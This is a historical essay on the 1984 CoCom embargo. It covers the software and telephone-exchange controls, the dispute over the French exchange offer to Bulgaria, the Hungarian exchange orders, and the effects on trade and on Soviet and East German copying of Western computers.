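| Development systems, for writing and managing software | Systems for producing embargoed software; the programming environment for Ada, and its equivalents, parts and derivatives | Simpler tools |
| Programming systems, which translate programs into machine code | Compilers that produce code for a different model of computer; programs that turn machine code back into a readable language | Ordinary compilers; simple debugging tools |
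| Diagnostic and maintenance systems | Those for an embargoed development system | Others |
| Operating systems | Those for computers above the hardware limits; those for updating databases on line from remote terminals | Those for smaller computers without such functions |
| Application software, meaning everything else | Cryptology; artificial intelligence; some databases spread over several computers; programs for moving software between computers | Most business programs; moving software between two legally exported computers |

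Several of these clauses make more sense as obstacles to copying. A buyer who could turn machine code back into readable form could study and change a Western program, and one who could adapt software to a different machine could move it from a legally imported computer to a Soviet one. Ada was listed for a more direct reason, since the US Defense Department used it.

The clause on artificial intelligence covered programs that let a computer perform functions "normally associated with human perception and reasoning or learning". It set no minimum level of ability, so a literal reading would have included even chess programs sold in toy shops.

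### A retail spreadsheet

A spreadsheet program sold in shops on a floppy disk for the IBM PC was application software, and none of the clauses described it. An engineer could have used it for missile calculations, but the test was what the publisher had designed it to do.

If the publisher rewrote a spreadsheet program for a computer from a Soviet-bloc series, the export decision could change. The exemption for such machines covered programs "designed for and limited to" accounting and similar work, but a spreadsheet can calculate almost anything. An official could reasonably have refused the spreadsheet while approving a payroll program for the same computer.

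The *Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations* also define "standard commercially available" software, by four conditions:

1. Suppliers commonly sold it to general buyers outside the communist countries, though they could still adjust some settings for individual customers.
2. Its makers had designed and produced it for civil use.
3. They had not designed or modified it for a computer series from a communist country.
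4. They supplied it in a commonly distributed form.

The spreadsheet for the IBM PC met all four. But Hong Kong's text never applies the definition, and it marks the first eleven notes to the item "Not used", as it does most of the notes to the computer item. According to Flowe, such notes in the American version of the computer item determined which computers a government could license without CoCom review. One of the missing software notes therefore probably allowed easier licensing for standard programs that the item covered. If so, the mass-market exemption had two parts: most retail programs were never on the list, and a few that were could be licensed more easily.

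A later European list has a more general exemption. Its General Software Note, printed in the Official Journal of the European Union, overrides the software controls in most of the list. It exempts programs that shops sell from stock without restriction, over the counter or by mail, telephone or electronic order, if users can install them without substantial help from the supplier. An official can check how a company sells a program much more easily than how a customer might use it.

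American exporters had less freedom than the Pentagon's description implied. Flowe advised them that programs outside the list still came under the rules for technical data, which generally required a licence for exports to the Soviet bloc and China. Donald Weadon, who represented high-technology companies on export matters, told Schrage that the rules would cover all software not in the public domain, with controls ranging from a CoCom review to a letter of assurance. The San Francisco Chronicle reported that software would generally be free of restrictions once the government had approved the computer it ran on. An American company could export a spreadsheet fairly easily with an approved computer, but it could not safely assume that it needed no licence to sell the spreadsheet separately in Moscow.

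### A networking program for a controlled computer

The *Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations* define a local area network as a system through which any number of independent devices can communicate directly within a limited area, such as a building or a plant. A program that let several VAX superminis in a factory exchange files served this purpose, so it was under embargo whatever its price or speed.

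The item's one exemption for software of this kind covered only the minimum programs for certain computers inside other equipment. The supplier had to deliver them with the equipment in machine-executable form, so that the buyer could run them but not easily alter them. The factory could not have used this exemption because a general-purpose VAX was not part of another product.

The purpose clause applied regardless of the computer's power, so the list also included a networking program for small office machines, even if a shop sold it next to the spreadsheet. Its seller would have needed the concession for standard software. The spreadsheet's publisher might have faced the same problem if it had released a version for several users on an office network, because the clause covered software "designed or modified" for networking.

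### Designs and blueprints

Perle presented the ban on exporting computer-making technology as one of the agreement's major successes. According to *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc*, American companies already faced tight legal limits on exporting know-how, but no other CoCom government had similar laws. The other members were expected to introduce them after the technical committee met in September.

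American law covered know-how through its definition of technical data, which Flowe quotes. The definition included any information that someone could use to design, produce or reconstruct an article, whether it came as a blueprint, a model or a technical service. An engineer who explained a production process to a foreign customer could therefore be exporting.

The *Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations* restricted the technology for developing, producing or using computers even if the computers could be exported freely. A company could sell an Apple II to a Hungarian school, but it could not sell the Hungarian government the drawings for making one. It could give the buyer only the minimum information needed to use the machine.

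The controls on manufacturing technology exempted simple peripherals such as keyboards, printers and card readers, but not floppy disk drives, even though the slower and smaller drives were not themselves under embargo. A similar clause controlled the technology for writing software, again including software that was not under embargo. It exempted technical data in the public domain, such as published programming textbooks.

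Restricting manufacturing know-how made sense because a thousand imported computers would wear out or become obsolete, while a working production line could supply an army for years and help engineers learn to design the next model. CoCom was also lifting controls on millions of small computers at the time, and the Pentagon needed some way to keep the Soviet Union from learning to make them.

The idea was less new than Perle's presentation suggested, since Washington had already insisted in 1974 on restricting computer know-how and factories. In 1984 it gained a wider embargo and a promise of legislation from governments whose companies had faced fewer legal obstacles than American ones, though the promise would have little effect until each government acted on it.

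Governments could enforce export laws on know-how best against open commercial deals. A contract to build a computer factory takes years and involves payments, visiting engineers and large shipments of equipment, much of which CoCom controlled separately. A stolen drawing leaves fewer traces, but it rarely contains all the information needed for production, so the embargo could slow Soviet manufacturers even if some documents got through.

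The controls were harder to apply to ordinary scientific contact. The San Francisco Chronicle warned that the American rules might limit technical discussions of software with foreigners at universities, including visitors from non-aligned Yugoslavia. Schrage reported that the Pentagon had also asked technical societies to keep foreigners out of some meetings.

### Enforcing the software rules

Bryen of the Pentagon told Schrage that enforcing the software rules would be "problematic -- everybody knows that", because people could copy programs, carry them abroad or send them over international telephone lines. Kristof (1985), in *U.S. Eases Software Trade Position*, noted that even some of the most complex programs fitted on a floppy disk that could be carried in a shirt pocket.

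Software could practically be exported by telephone. A floppy disk for the IBM PC held 360 kilobytes, or about 2.9 million bits. A modem that sent 1,200 bits per second could transmit the contents of a full disk in less than an hour, without customs inspection. Item 1566 defined software as programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression", a definition that fit disks better than telephone transmissions.

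The US government soon gave up one attempt to track software more closely. The rules of December 1984 required an individual licence to export listed programs anywhere except Canada, so an American company would have needed one to sell an Ada development system in London. The industry protested that this would hurt American firms without stopping diversion. In April 1985 Archey of the Commerce Department announced that the government would not require such licences for friendly countries. He saw no benefit to national security in "getting into these thousands of transactions".

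Archey called this a clarification, but it required a change in the regulations. Flowe reports that on 26 April the government moved the contents of entry 1566A from its list of controlled commodities to the rules for technical data. Exporters to most non-communist countries now needed only a written assurance that the customer would not pass the program on to the Soviet bloc. Flowe thought a software licence's ordinary clause against copying might often be enough.

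Archey argued in part that the other CoCom members would apply the same policy towards the East. That was reasonable for sales to Britain or Japan, but the change also covered neutral countries such as Austria, which were not bound by CoCom membership. The Pentagon had just begun to review some exports to Austria because it feared diversion. For software, the government now relied largely on the customer's promise.

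*Control of Soviet access to computer technology*, a March 1985 note by JMC (1985), makes a more hopeful argument. JMC is probably John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford. He wrote that acquiring computer technology now meant copying successive versions of complicated hardware and software, which offered new possibilities for control. A smuggled program gradually goes out of date, and its user cannot openly ask the supplier for corrections. These problems would have mattered a good deal for a large development system but hardly at all for a finished spreadsheet program.

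## Telephone exchanges and the embargo until 1988

The July 1984 agreement also gave telephone exchanges and data networks their own entry on the Industrial List, item 1567. CoCom's members agreed not to sell advanced electronic exchanges to the Soviet bloc until 1988. By the end of August a French company had offered one to Bulgaria for delivery when the embargo ended, and the members disagreed about whether the agreement allowed this.

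### From moving contacts to stored programs

A telephone exchange connects a caller to another local line or to a trunk circuit leading to another exchange. In an electromechanical exchange, the dialled digits drive relays and switches that close metal contacts until the call has a continuous path. Much of the routing depends on the wiring, so engineers have to alter the equipment to change the routes. Hungary's Budavox group still made exchanges of this type in 1988, under licence from a Swedish manufacturer, according to an Ericsson newsletter for managers (1988).

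In a stored-program-controlled exchange, a computer reads the dialled number, looks up a route in its memory and sets up the connection. The telephone company can change numbers and routes by entering new data, even from a distant maintenance centre.

Speech can still be analogue in such an exchange. A space-division exchange gives each call its own physical path, while a time-division exchange lets many calls share a path by giving each a brief slot in turn. A fully digital exchange carries speech as a stream of numbers, usually at 64,000 bits per second in each direction, so a link of 2 million bits per second can carry about thirty calls.

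### What an army could do with one

Armed forces everywhere used the civilian telephone network for administration and strategic communications, so a better civilian network also helped the military. *Digital SPC Switching Technology* (Fischman 1990), a study for the Pentagon, listed the features that mattered most, including adaptive routing, which sends a call by another path when the first circuits are busy or out of order. If an attack destroyed one city's exchange, calls between two other cities could go around it without an operator's help.

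Another feature, multi-level call pre-emption, lets a high-priority caller, such as a general in a crisis, take over a circuit that a less important caller is using. Common channel signalling sends the instructions for many calls over one separate channel, which makes connections faster and gives the operator more control over the network. Digital speech is also easier to encrypt, because the signal does not have to change between analogue and digital form along the way.

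Packet switching divides data into short blocks, each with its destination attached, and the exchanges store each block briefly before passing it on. Many computers can share the same lines, and a suitable network can send blocks over whatever links still work. This could be useful for connecting radar stations and command posts, though banks and airlines wanted packet switching for similar reasons.

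Ordinary civilian exchanges lacked some of these features. Fischman compared four leading European designs: Alcatel's E 10 and System 12, Siemens's EWSD and Ericsson's AXE. All four had adaptive routing and common channel signalling, but none had multi-level pre-emption built in. An army that bought one would have needed to add pre-emption, probably by changing the software. Fischman thought engineers could develop such military features fairly easily from technology already on sale.

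### A ban with an end date

Britain and France had resisted strict controls on exchanges, and both had exchanges to sell, including the British System X and the French E 10. Lewis reported that the compromise set "common parameters" that would limit Soviet access to advanced technology and ensure fair competition between Western companies bidding for approved contracts.

The second aim implies that CoCom still expected to approve some sales, but Getler reported a four-year ban on highly sophisticated exchanges. The two accounts are compatible if the technical limits allowed sales of simpler equipment but barred sales of advanced equipment until 1988.

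The 1988 deadline let the Pentagon stop deliveries to Eastern Europe for four years, but it also let the European manufacturers tell customers when to expect an exchange. The delay could have lasting effects because telephone administrations keep exchanges for a long time. A country that could not wait might have bought older equipment and used it well into the 1990s.

### The limits in item 1567

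Hong Kong's regulations contain the item as it stood in 1988, and its details may differ from those of 1984. The first of its three parts covered all equipment for switching data or messages, including packet switches and equipment for local and wide area networks. That part had no minimum speed and no exemptions, so even slow packet switches were under embargo.

The second part covered every exchange in which a computer set up the connections, with three exemptions. The *Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations* give these main conditions:

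| Exempt equipment | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Key telephone systems, small office systems whose users select lines with buttons | No direct dialling into a shared group of outside lines; not designed for upgrading to a private exchange |
| Telegraph exchanges | Civilian use; standard telex-type services; no more than 300 baud, or roughly 30 characters per second |
| Private telephone exchanges | Analogue switching; fixed civilian use; voice channels of 3,100 hertz; control channels of no more than 9,600 bits per second; limits on trunk circuits; no multi-level pre-emption or common channel signalling |

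A private exchange connects the extensions in an institution, such as a hotel or a ministry, to each other and to the public network. A hotel in Prague could therefore buy a computer-controlled exchange if it was analogue and met the other conditions. Under these exemptions, the Czechoslovak telephone administration could not buy a computer-controlled exchange for its public network, even an analogue one. The item did not cover electromechanical exchanges because they had no stored program.

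The limits on trunk circuits were probably meant to keep a private exchange from serving as a junction in a larger network. An exchange with fewer than 100 extensions could have trunk circuits equal to 35 per cent of that number, and one with 100 or more only 20 per cent. A customer with 99 extensions could therefore have 34 trunk circuits, but a customer with 100 could have only 20 and needed 170 extensions to have 34.

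The 3,100-hertz limit kept each channel to the width of an ordinary voice call. A user could still send data through the channel with a modem, at several thousand bits per second. The *Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations* note that engineers could convert some analogue exchanges with wider channels to digital use by modifying their input circuits. That would explain why the item limited channel width as well as requiring analogue switching.

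Item 1567 treated an embedded computer as a component of the exchange and, unlike the computer bands, set no processing data rate for the exchange as a whole. However, the exemption for private exchanges referred back to the computer item and did not cover exchanges containing certain embargoed computers.

Even for exempt exchanges, the supplier could provide only the minimum software needed to install, run and maintain the equipment, and only in machine-executable form. The *Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations* also ruled out programs that would let the buyer modify the general software. If the supplier needed extra software to put the exchange into service, it had to keep control of that software and take it home afterwards. These conditions made it harder for a buyer to add priority calls later.

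The third part of the item covered know-how, including the technology for making exempt exchanges, so an East European government could import a small analogue exchange but not obtain a licence to manufacture it. Buyers were likely to find this restriction especially unwelcome. Fischman found that exporters often had to set up local production to win an order, and almost always had to transfer their latest technology.

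### The French offer to Bulgaria

The nationalised French company Alcatel-Thomson offered Bulgaria an electronic exchange for delivery in 1988. The French government thought this complied with the agreement, because the company would export nothing until the embargo expired. According to *NRC Handelsblad* (JPRS translation), the Americans said the French were looking for loopholes. A diplomat from another leading West European member told the newspaper that France could count on support.

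Bolkestein, the Dutch minister for foreign trade, publicly defended the offer. He said the French were keeping to the letter of the agreement and "that is good enough". In his view, CoCom should enforce the list its members had agreed on and nobody should demand more. He also accused Washington of hedging its bets by pursuing a national policy alongside the international one.

The French had the better argument about the wording, at least as the newspapers described it. An embargo on exports until 1988 does not obviously forbid a company from discussing exports that would take place after 1988. A large exchange also takes time to order, build and install, so if companies had been unable to bid before the embargo ended, their customers would have waited until well after it ended.

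The Americans still had reason to worry. Once Alcatel-Thomson had a contract, the French government would have a strong commercial interest in opposing any extension of the embargo. The offer could also hurt companies that had interpreted the agreement more strictly and waited, which was hard to reconcile with the aim of fair competition. Although a price and a delivery date reveal little, a bid that included detailed manufacturing documents might have violated the know-how rule, and therefore the letter of the agreement as well as its spirit.

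Bolkestein also complained about consistency, saying the list must apply fully to China, for which the United States often asked CoCom for exceptions. A CoCom diplomat told *NRC Handelsblad* that Washington requested more exceptions for China than for the Soviet Union. Exceptions for the Soviet Union had been informally halted, which makes that comparison less informative. But China obtained much better access to exchange technology. By 1990, according to Fischman, a joint venture in Shanghai was already manufacturing System 12, which was still only planned for Hungary.

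### The contest for the Hungarian order

Hungary wanted modern digital exchanges for its telephone network. The Austrian magazine *Profil*, in another article that JPRS translated, valued the deal to supply them at 2 billion schillings, or roughly $100 million at the time. Ericsson voluntarily gave up the deal, and its headquarters explained that the American government would refuse export permits for the American components in Ericsson's equipment.

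Sweden was not a CoCom member, so item 1567 did not bind Ericsson directly, but American control over components was enough to make the company withdraw without applying for permission. The withdrawal also shows why West European governments disliked Washington's claim to control goods after they left the United States.

Two Austrian companies, Kapsch and Schrack, hoped to win the order together. They had licensed their digital technology from Northern Telecom of Canada, a CoCom country. In August 1984 the Financial Times reported that Northern Telecom had withdrawn from the deal. Helmut Reisenberger, a spokesman for Schrack, could not imagine that the Canadians would pull out. Without them, the Austrians had no digital exchange to offer. Ferdinand Lacina, an Austrian under-secretary, planned to go to Paris to ask CoCom to clear the Canadian technology, though Austria had no seat on the committee.

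Standard Elektrik Lorenz (SEL), the West German subsidiary of the American company ITT, then presented itself as the most promising bidder. It expected the government in Bonn to obtain approval for the sale. By 24 August, according to *NRC Handelsblad*, Hungary had placed the order with SEL, which hoped to start exporting in 1987, a year before the embargo ended.

This made the dispute over Bulgaria awkward for Washington. *NRC Handelsblad* reported that if CoCom accepted the French position, ITT could automatically accept the Hungarian order too. If the United States had objected to contracts signed in advance, it would have hurt an American multinational as well as a French company. But the French argument could not justify a delivery in 1987. SEL needed an exception for that, and a government whose own company was waiting until 1988 would have had little reason to grant one.

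A Schrack employee told *Profil* that SEL would probably get clearance and the Austrians would not. He expected the official reason to be that a partly American company was easier to control. The magazine thought this would be unfair to neutral Austria, which would lose business for the sake of American policy while an American company profited.

The suspicion was understandable, but there were other explanations. SEL was based in West Germany, a CoCom member whose government could argue the company's case inside the committee. Washington also distrusted Austria because illegal trade passed through it. Both facts would have favoured SEL even if nobody had wanted to help ITT.

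### The French exchange already in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union was manufacturing a French digital exchange, the Thomson-CSF MT 20/25, by 1990, according to Fischman's list. The list gives no date for the transfer, but the transfer was probably arranged before the July 1984 agreement, because by that summer the French were bidding under the joint name Alcatel-Thomson.

If so, the embargo came too late to keep the Soviet Union from learning how a Western digital exchange worked. It could still deny Soviet engineers newer designs and further factories, but it was harder to justify refusing Bulgaria a finished exchange on the grounds that Moscow might study it. The stronger argument for refusal was that each additional digital exchange could improve communications within the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance.

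The earlier transfer may also help explain the American reaction to the Bulgarian offer. A French company had already supplied the technology once, and its successor was taking orders to be filled when the new embargo ended. The French could have concluded from the same history that there was less technology left to protect.

### What happened in 1988

CoCom eased the embargo for at least some customers in 1988. In January, its members agreed at Versailles to shorten their control lists and spend more on enforcing the remaining controls, according to *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products* (Lachica and Browning, 1988). By November, Ericsson had reported that relaxed rules allowed sales of digital telephone equipment to Eastern Europe. Ferenc Valter, the deputy president of Hungary's telecommunications administration, announced that the country would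 now expand its overloaded network. In Europe, only Albania and Poland had fewer telephones per person than Hungary.

Hungary was the first country in the Soviet bloc to benefit. Ericsson, which had given up the Hungarian order four years earlier, sold Hungary an AXE exchange for international calls to and from Budapest, with staff training included in the contract. The company made the exchange in Sweden and planned to hand it over by the end of 1988. Ericsson again needed American permission to re-export the American components, but this time it applied and received permission.

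The sale was worth $7.5 million, less than a tenth of the deal *Profil* had described in 1984. It improved Hungary's international connections but could not by itself modernise the national network. Hungary later turned to a joint venture between Alcatel and the Hungarian company Videoton to do that. Fischman reported plans for the venture to make exchange equipment for 300,000 lines a year, with a technology transfer that would allow full production by 1992. Alcatel, which had meanwhile acquired SEL from ITT, thus won a large part in the Hungarian market.

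Ericsson called the Budapest exchange the first fully digital one in Eastern Europe. If this was true, SEL did not begin deliveries in 1987, though it had hoped to, and Bulgaria had not yet received a digital exchange from the French. Ericsson was probably not counting the Soviet Union, where the Thomson-CSF design may already have been in use.

The French had won their argument about when they could deliver, but it is less clear whether Alcatel ever delivered the Bulgarian exchange. Fischman names Siemens as Bulgaria's main supplier of digital exchanges in 1990. He also mentions information that Alcatel's E 10 might have been transferred to Bulgaria and produced there, as well as in Poland and Czechoslovakia, but calls the details inconclusive.

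### A control that outlived its deadline

Item 1567 remained in force after 1988. Fischman wrote in December 1990 that CoCom still controlled certain features under the item, although two administrative notes, numbers 6 and 7, had loosened it. Hong Kong's 1988 version has no expiry date and omits the first seven notes, along with most of the notes on computers.

Most likely, the item was permanent and only the complete ban on advanced exchanges was temporary. When the ban ended, CoCom could have used the notes to allow some exchanges while keeping control of others. The members may instead have extended part of the ban and then negotiated exceptions to it. Either way, companies still needed permission for sales that the French had expected to be free to make.

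Suppliers adapted their products to the remaining controls. Alcatel proposed a joint venture to make System 12 in the Soviet Union, using factories in Ufa and Leningrad. The Soviet version would have lacked Signalling System No. 7, the standard form of common channel signalling, which was one of the features that item 1567 had singled out. It would also have lacked the functions of an integrated services digital network, which carries speech and data over the same line.

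Other Western companies were competing for Soviet business. The Italian manufacturer Italtel was a possible alternative to Alcatel, and Siemens had agreed to supply equipment with which Soviet factories could build their own digital exchanges. Fischman did not know whether anyone had applied to CoCom for approval.

He concluded that control of the technology "may not be feasible". Brazil, Finland, India, South Korea, Sweden and Yugoslavia, all outside CoCom, had developed their own digital exchanges. The Finnish company Nokia had already sold its smaller DX 200 to the Soviet Union. This is good evidence that a determined buyer could find an exchange somewhere, but the study was preliminary and relied partly on company brochures and trade journals. It does not establish that every supplier could have provided large exchanges in the quantities the Soviet bloc wanted.

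CoCom kept some telephone controls as the Eastern bloc broke up. Tech Monitor reported that the list members agreed on in 1991 would limit the Soviet Union to telephone technology more than ten years old. The American negotiator, Allan Wendt, said this matched Soviet needs. Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary already had looser rules, particularly for telephone equipment. The United States also kept strict controls on fibre-optic cables, partly because its National Security Agency argued that they were harder to tap than ordinary telephone wires.

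On 30 March 1994 the American government lifted its restrictions on most commercial telecommunications equipment for Russia, Eastern Europe and China, which allowed AT&T to freely sell equipment for switching long-distance calls to civilian customers there (*U.S. Moves to Simplify Overseas Technology Sales*, Los Angeles Times, 1994). CoCom closed the next day.

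## What the limits did to trade and to Soviet computing

In 1983 American companies sold the Soviet bloc $13 million worth of computers and $2 million worth of semiconductor devices, according to *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc*. These sales were about half a per cent of the $2.9 billion in American exports to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe that the U.S. International Trade Commission recorded that year. Commerce Department analysts expected electronics sales to rise markedly after the July 1984 agreement.

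### Forecasts and sales

That July, Calonius and Karlin found that European makers of small computers were interested but cautious. The British company Oric was negotiating with distributors in Hungary and Yugoslavia. Peter Harding, who ran its export business, thought customers in Eastern Europe would buy at most 100,000 microcomputers of all makes in the next twelve months, compared with about two million in Britain in 1985. But he believed the Soviet-bloc market could reach a million a year within two years. Applied Computer Techniques, another British manufacturer, first planned to ask its 20 to 30 component suppliers, most of them American, whether they objected.

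The orders companies had received were tiny. Sinclair had sold 400 of its ZX81 computers to Czechoslovakia and had no other sales in prospect. At the lowest London price of $53, the order was worth about $21,000. The president of the French manufacturer Thomson had not considered the Eastern market and said there was not a lot of money there.

It is hard to tell whether the rise Commerce analysts expected took place, because the available trade figures for 1985 combine computers with vehicles, aircraft and industrial machines. American exports in this category to the Soviet Union hardly changed, from $110.2 million in 1984 to $111.9 million in 1985, while those to Eastern Europe grew from $75.4 million to $133.2 million. Sales to Poland rose by 41 per cent, although CoCom's members had stopped seeking exceptions for both Poland and the Soviet Union. Both countries faced the same limits on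 computers, so the limits cannot explain the difference in growth.

Exports of machinery and transport equipment to the remaining communist countries, almost entirely China, more than doubled, from about $0.9 billion to $1.9 billion. This was partly because the United States was making it easier for China to buy advanced technology. According to Kuttner's paper for the Economic Policy Institute, *Industrial Policy in Reverse*, American requests to CoCom for exceptions for China peaked at 3,800 in 1985. China was also buying equipment to expand its energy production and transport.

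GAO's *Export Controls* (1990) puts approved licences for exports to the Soviet Union from 1987 to 1989 at $2.6 billion, covering goods of all kinds. These licences only gave permission to sell, and the Commerce Department could not tell how many of the exports companies had shipped. Several companies may also have held licences for the same contract. In May 1989 Washington ended its policy of refusing exceptions for the Soviet Union. From June to December it approved only about $1.3 million in sales that needed a general exception, most of them computers and related equipment.

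The largest reported deal came in 1989, when the West German company Siemens agreed to sell the Soviet Union a billion dollars' worth of personal computers. Kuttner, who reports the deal, writes that the Commerce Department discouraged the American company Atari from even applying for a licence for a similar one. If Siemens delivered the full order, it was worth more than seventy times what American companies had earned from computer sales to the whole bloc in 1983. Harding's optimism about personal computers may therefore have been justified but too early.

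### What the controls cost exporters

The most widely quoted estimate of the cost to American companies comes from the National Academy of Sciences' *Balancing the National Interest* (1987). In an appendix to the report, *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, the economic consultant William Finan estimated that national security controls directly cost $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. He attributed $5.9 billion of this to lost sales in Western countries and only $1.4 billion to lost sales in the Soviet bloc and China. Administrative costs, reduced research, denied licences and lost profits accounted for about half a billion dollars each.

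American companies lost so many sales to the West because they needed licences to export listed goods even to allies. Finan estimated that 97 per cent of licensed sales went to Western destinations. A West German factory that wanted an American computer might have to wait for approval and then ask again before reselling the machine. If a Japanese company offered a similar product without these requirements, the factory had a good reason to choose it.

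The performance limits can explain only a small part of the $9.3 billion in lost Eastern sales, because that figure covered all kinds of goods and many of the losses would have remained under somewhat higher limits. But the limits did affect Western trade indirectly, because they helped to determine which computers were on the list and needed a licence.

Finan thought his estimate was conservative, since it left out small companies that never tried to export and long-term damage to customer relationships. But it may be too high, because it adds lost profits to lost sales, which already include some of those profits. The Congressional Research Service (2000) later warned that lost sales alone are likely to be an inaccurate measure of economic cost. Workers and factories that lose an export order can often produce something else, though perhaps less profitably.

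Kuttner reports that in 1984 the US government fined the Digital Equipment Corporation several million dollars because the company should have known that a West German buyer would divert a VAX computer to Bulgaria. Afterwards Digital needed individual licences to supply established customers in Western Europe, and even its own facilities there.

Richard Perle denounced the Academy's report and the panel that wrote it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*. The panel was hard to dismiss as a group of exporters, because its chairman, Lew Allen, had led the US Air Force and the National Security Agency, and its members included a former defence secretary, Melvin Laird. The members unanimously supported controls in principle but thought the American system covered too many goods of little military importance. One American customs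 officer stationed abroad told them that he and his colleagues spent most of their time "chasing after PCs".

To estimate the benefits of the controls, a study sponsored by the Pentagon in 1985 examined 79 rejected applications. It estimated that approving them would have saved the Soviet Union $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year. The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, a chapter of the 1987 report, notes that the study did not check whether the Soviets could have obtained the technology elsewhere or used it successfully. The Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* cited a much larger Pentagon figure, saying that Soviet acquisitions cost Western defence budgets $20 billion to $50 billion a year. The National Academies panel found no support for that range in the study's text.

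### Copying IBM and Digital

Soviet and East European manufacturers had been copying Western computers since well before the 1984 agreement. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a formerly secret assessment, describes their main mainframe series, Ryad. The first generation imitated IBM's System/360 and the second its System/370, which spared the designers much of the cost of research and let their customers run IBM programs. Each generation reached customers seven to eight years after its IBM counterpart.

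The Soviet SM-3 and SM-4 minicomputers imitated Digital's PDP-11 and could run its software without modification. The copies were useful, but factories made few of them. In 1979 Soviet officials hoped to be making 1,000 SM minicomputers a year by 1982, despite reliability problems. Digital had almost 100,000 PDP-11s installed worldwide by the end of 1981.

Engineers also copied computers that the West was free to sell. In 1985 a group in Ukraine reverse-engineered the main chip of the Sinclair ZX Spectrum, a cheap home computer, and manufacturers in the Eastern bloc later made more than fifty versions of it. Under the 1984 agreement, Sinclair's home computers no longer needed an export licence. The copying must therefore have had other causes, probably including a shortage of Western currency and the wish for a domestic industry.

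### The K 1840

CoCom's rule on superminis kept East Germany from buying a VAX lawfully. In August 1985 the state manufacturer Robotron began developing a copy of the VAX-11/780, called the K 1840, in Dresden.

Robotron had a first prototype in April 1987 and built five more by September. It showed the machine publicly in October, received a national prize for it in 1988 and started production that June. The CIA dates the original to 1978, about ten years before the copy went into production.

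Seven of those ten years had passed before Robotron started development, which took less than three. This suggests that the engineering was not the main cause of the delay. The company may have had to wait for a VAX to study or for suitable chips. The bloc's joint minicomputer programme, which began in 1974, had also committed much of its effort to the older PDP-11 design.

In its 1985 assessment, the CIA expected the first Soviet 32-bit minicomputer by the end of that year. It thought engineers would find the smaller VAX-11/750 easier to copy than the 11/780, because its processor used four circuit boards instead of 23. Robotron copied the 11/780. Manufacturers in Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania and the Soviet Union also built computers based on the VAX.

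The K 1840 could execute about 1.1 million instructions per second. At the rough conversion of 32 bits per instruction, that is a PDR of 35 million, below the general limit of 48 million and in the band where CoCom presumed approval. But the machine gave programs up to four gigabytes of virtual memory, eight times the threshold for superminis. East Germany therefore needed a copy because of the supermini rule, and a higher speed limit would not have helped it.

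By 1990 Robotron had delivered 217 of these computers, about nine a month, at 1.9 million East German marks each. The Computer History Museum's *K1840 minicomputer* lists one marked 1989 that is now in a Californian collection. Robotron also built twenty prototypes of a successor based on the VAX-11/785. It stopped work on both models in mid-1990, when the currency union with West Germany exposed it to Western competitors and its old markets in the East collapsed.

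Robotron was one of the bloc's more capable manufacturers. In 1982 Seymour Goodman, an American specialist in the bloc's computer industries, attributed its relative success to greater organisational freedom and the profits it could earn from exports. Its competitors in neighbouring countries faced much the same Western embargo, so management must explain some of the difference in their results.

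### Machines that came through third countries

Some buyers in the Soviet bloc obtained originals illegally. In 1983 smugglers shipped a VAX-11/782 from the United States to South Africa and then in containers towards the Soviet Union. More than half of the equipment went through Sweden, where customs officers seized it, and the rest through West Germany. In December the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, put the computer on public display and said it would have helped the Soviets make more accurate and destructive weapons. Newspapers estimated its price at $1.1 million to $2 million, roughly a tenth of that year's legal American computer sales to the whole bloc.

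Other shipments were legal. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported that about $11 million worth of specialised computers and related equipment reached East Germany through Austria in the summer of 1986. American officials thought it had probably gone on to the Soviet Union. Two shipments had thus carried nearly as much American computer equipment, by value, as the bloc bought directly in all of 1983.

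The Academy's panel had better evidence on how well such efforts worked, from Soviet documents that French intelligence had obtained. About 70 per cent of the Western items that Soviet agencies sought and acquired were subject to export controls. The share was the same in 1981–1985 as in 1976–1980, when controls were looser. But the agencies met only about a third of their requirements each year, and intelligence sources estimated that they paid at least twice the market price for illegal goods. The panel concluded that controls made Western technology slower and more expensive to obtain but rarely stopped a determined buyer.

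Smuggling could supply a weapons laboratory or give engineers a model to copy, but it could hardly equip thousands of offices, because even a successful purchase might provide only one computer.

### How far behind the Soviet Union was

The CIA compared the dates when American and Soviet manufacturers first delivered equivalent civilian products. In early 1985 it estimated these American leads:

| Technology | American lead |
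|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 years |
| Mainframes | 7–8 years |
| Supercomputers | At least 9 years |
| Magnetic disks | About 10 years |

First deliveries make the gap look smaller than it was for most users. Including quantity, quality and value for money in the comparison added about four years to the lead in mainframes. Western and Japanese companies shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected that Soviet production was a hundred to a thousand times smaller, which would mean between 60,000 and 600,000.

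The gap had been similar for years. Time reported a lag of three to ten years when Washington blocked the sale of a $13 million computer to the Soviet Union, probably in 1977. A later CIA paper on Soviet plans for computer education put the hardware lag at four to ten years. These estimates are too rough to reveal a small change, but they don't suggest that the tighter controls of the early 1980s greatly widened the gap.

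### Whether the controls caused the lag

The CIA's 1985 assessment attributes the lag mainly to problems within the Soviet system and does not list export controls among the causes. Factories had to meet production quotas, even at the expense of quality, and managers gained little by taking risks on new products. Secrecy kept institutes from learning about one another's work. Factories sometimes had to redesign the design institutes' computers before they could make them. Officials also worried that widespread computers would weaken the state's control of information.

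The Soviet Union bought a complete Japanese-built factory in Yerevan, Soviet Armenia, and took it over in December 1976. It made plated-wire memory, an expensive type that resists radiation. The factory could produce 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, less than five per cent of its capacity for that period. The CIA's source blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals rather than the Japanese equipment. The Japanese supplier stopped making plated-wire memories in 1976, so the factory's product would have been outdated even if the factory had run perfectly.

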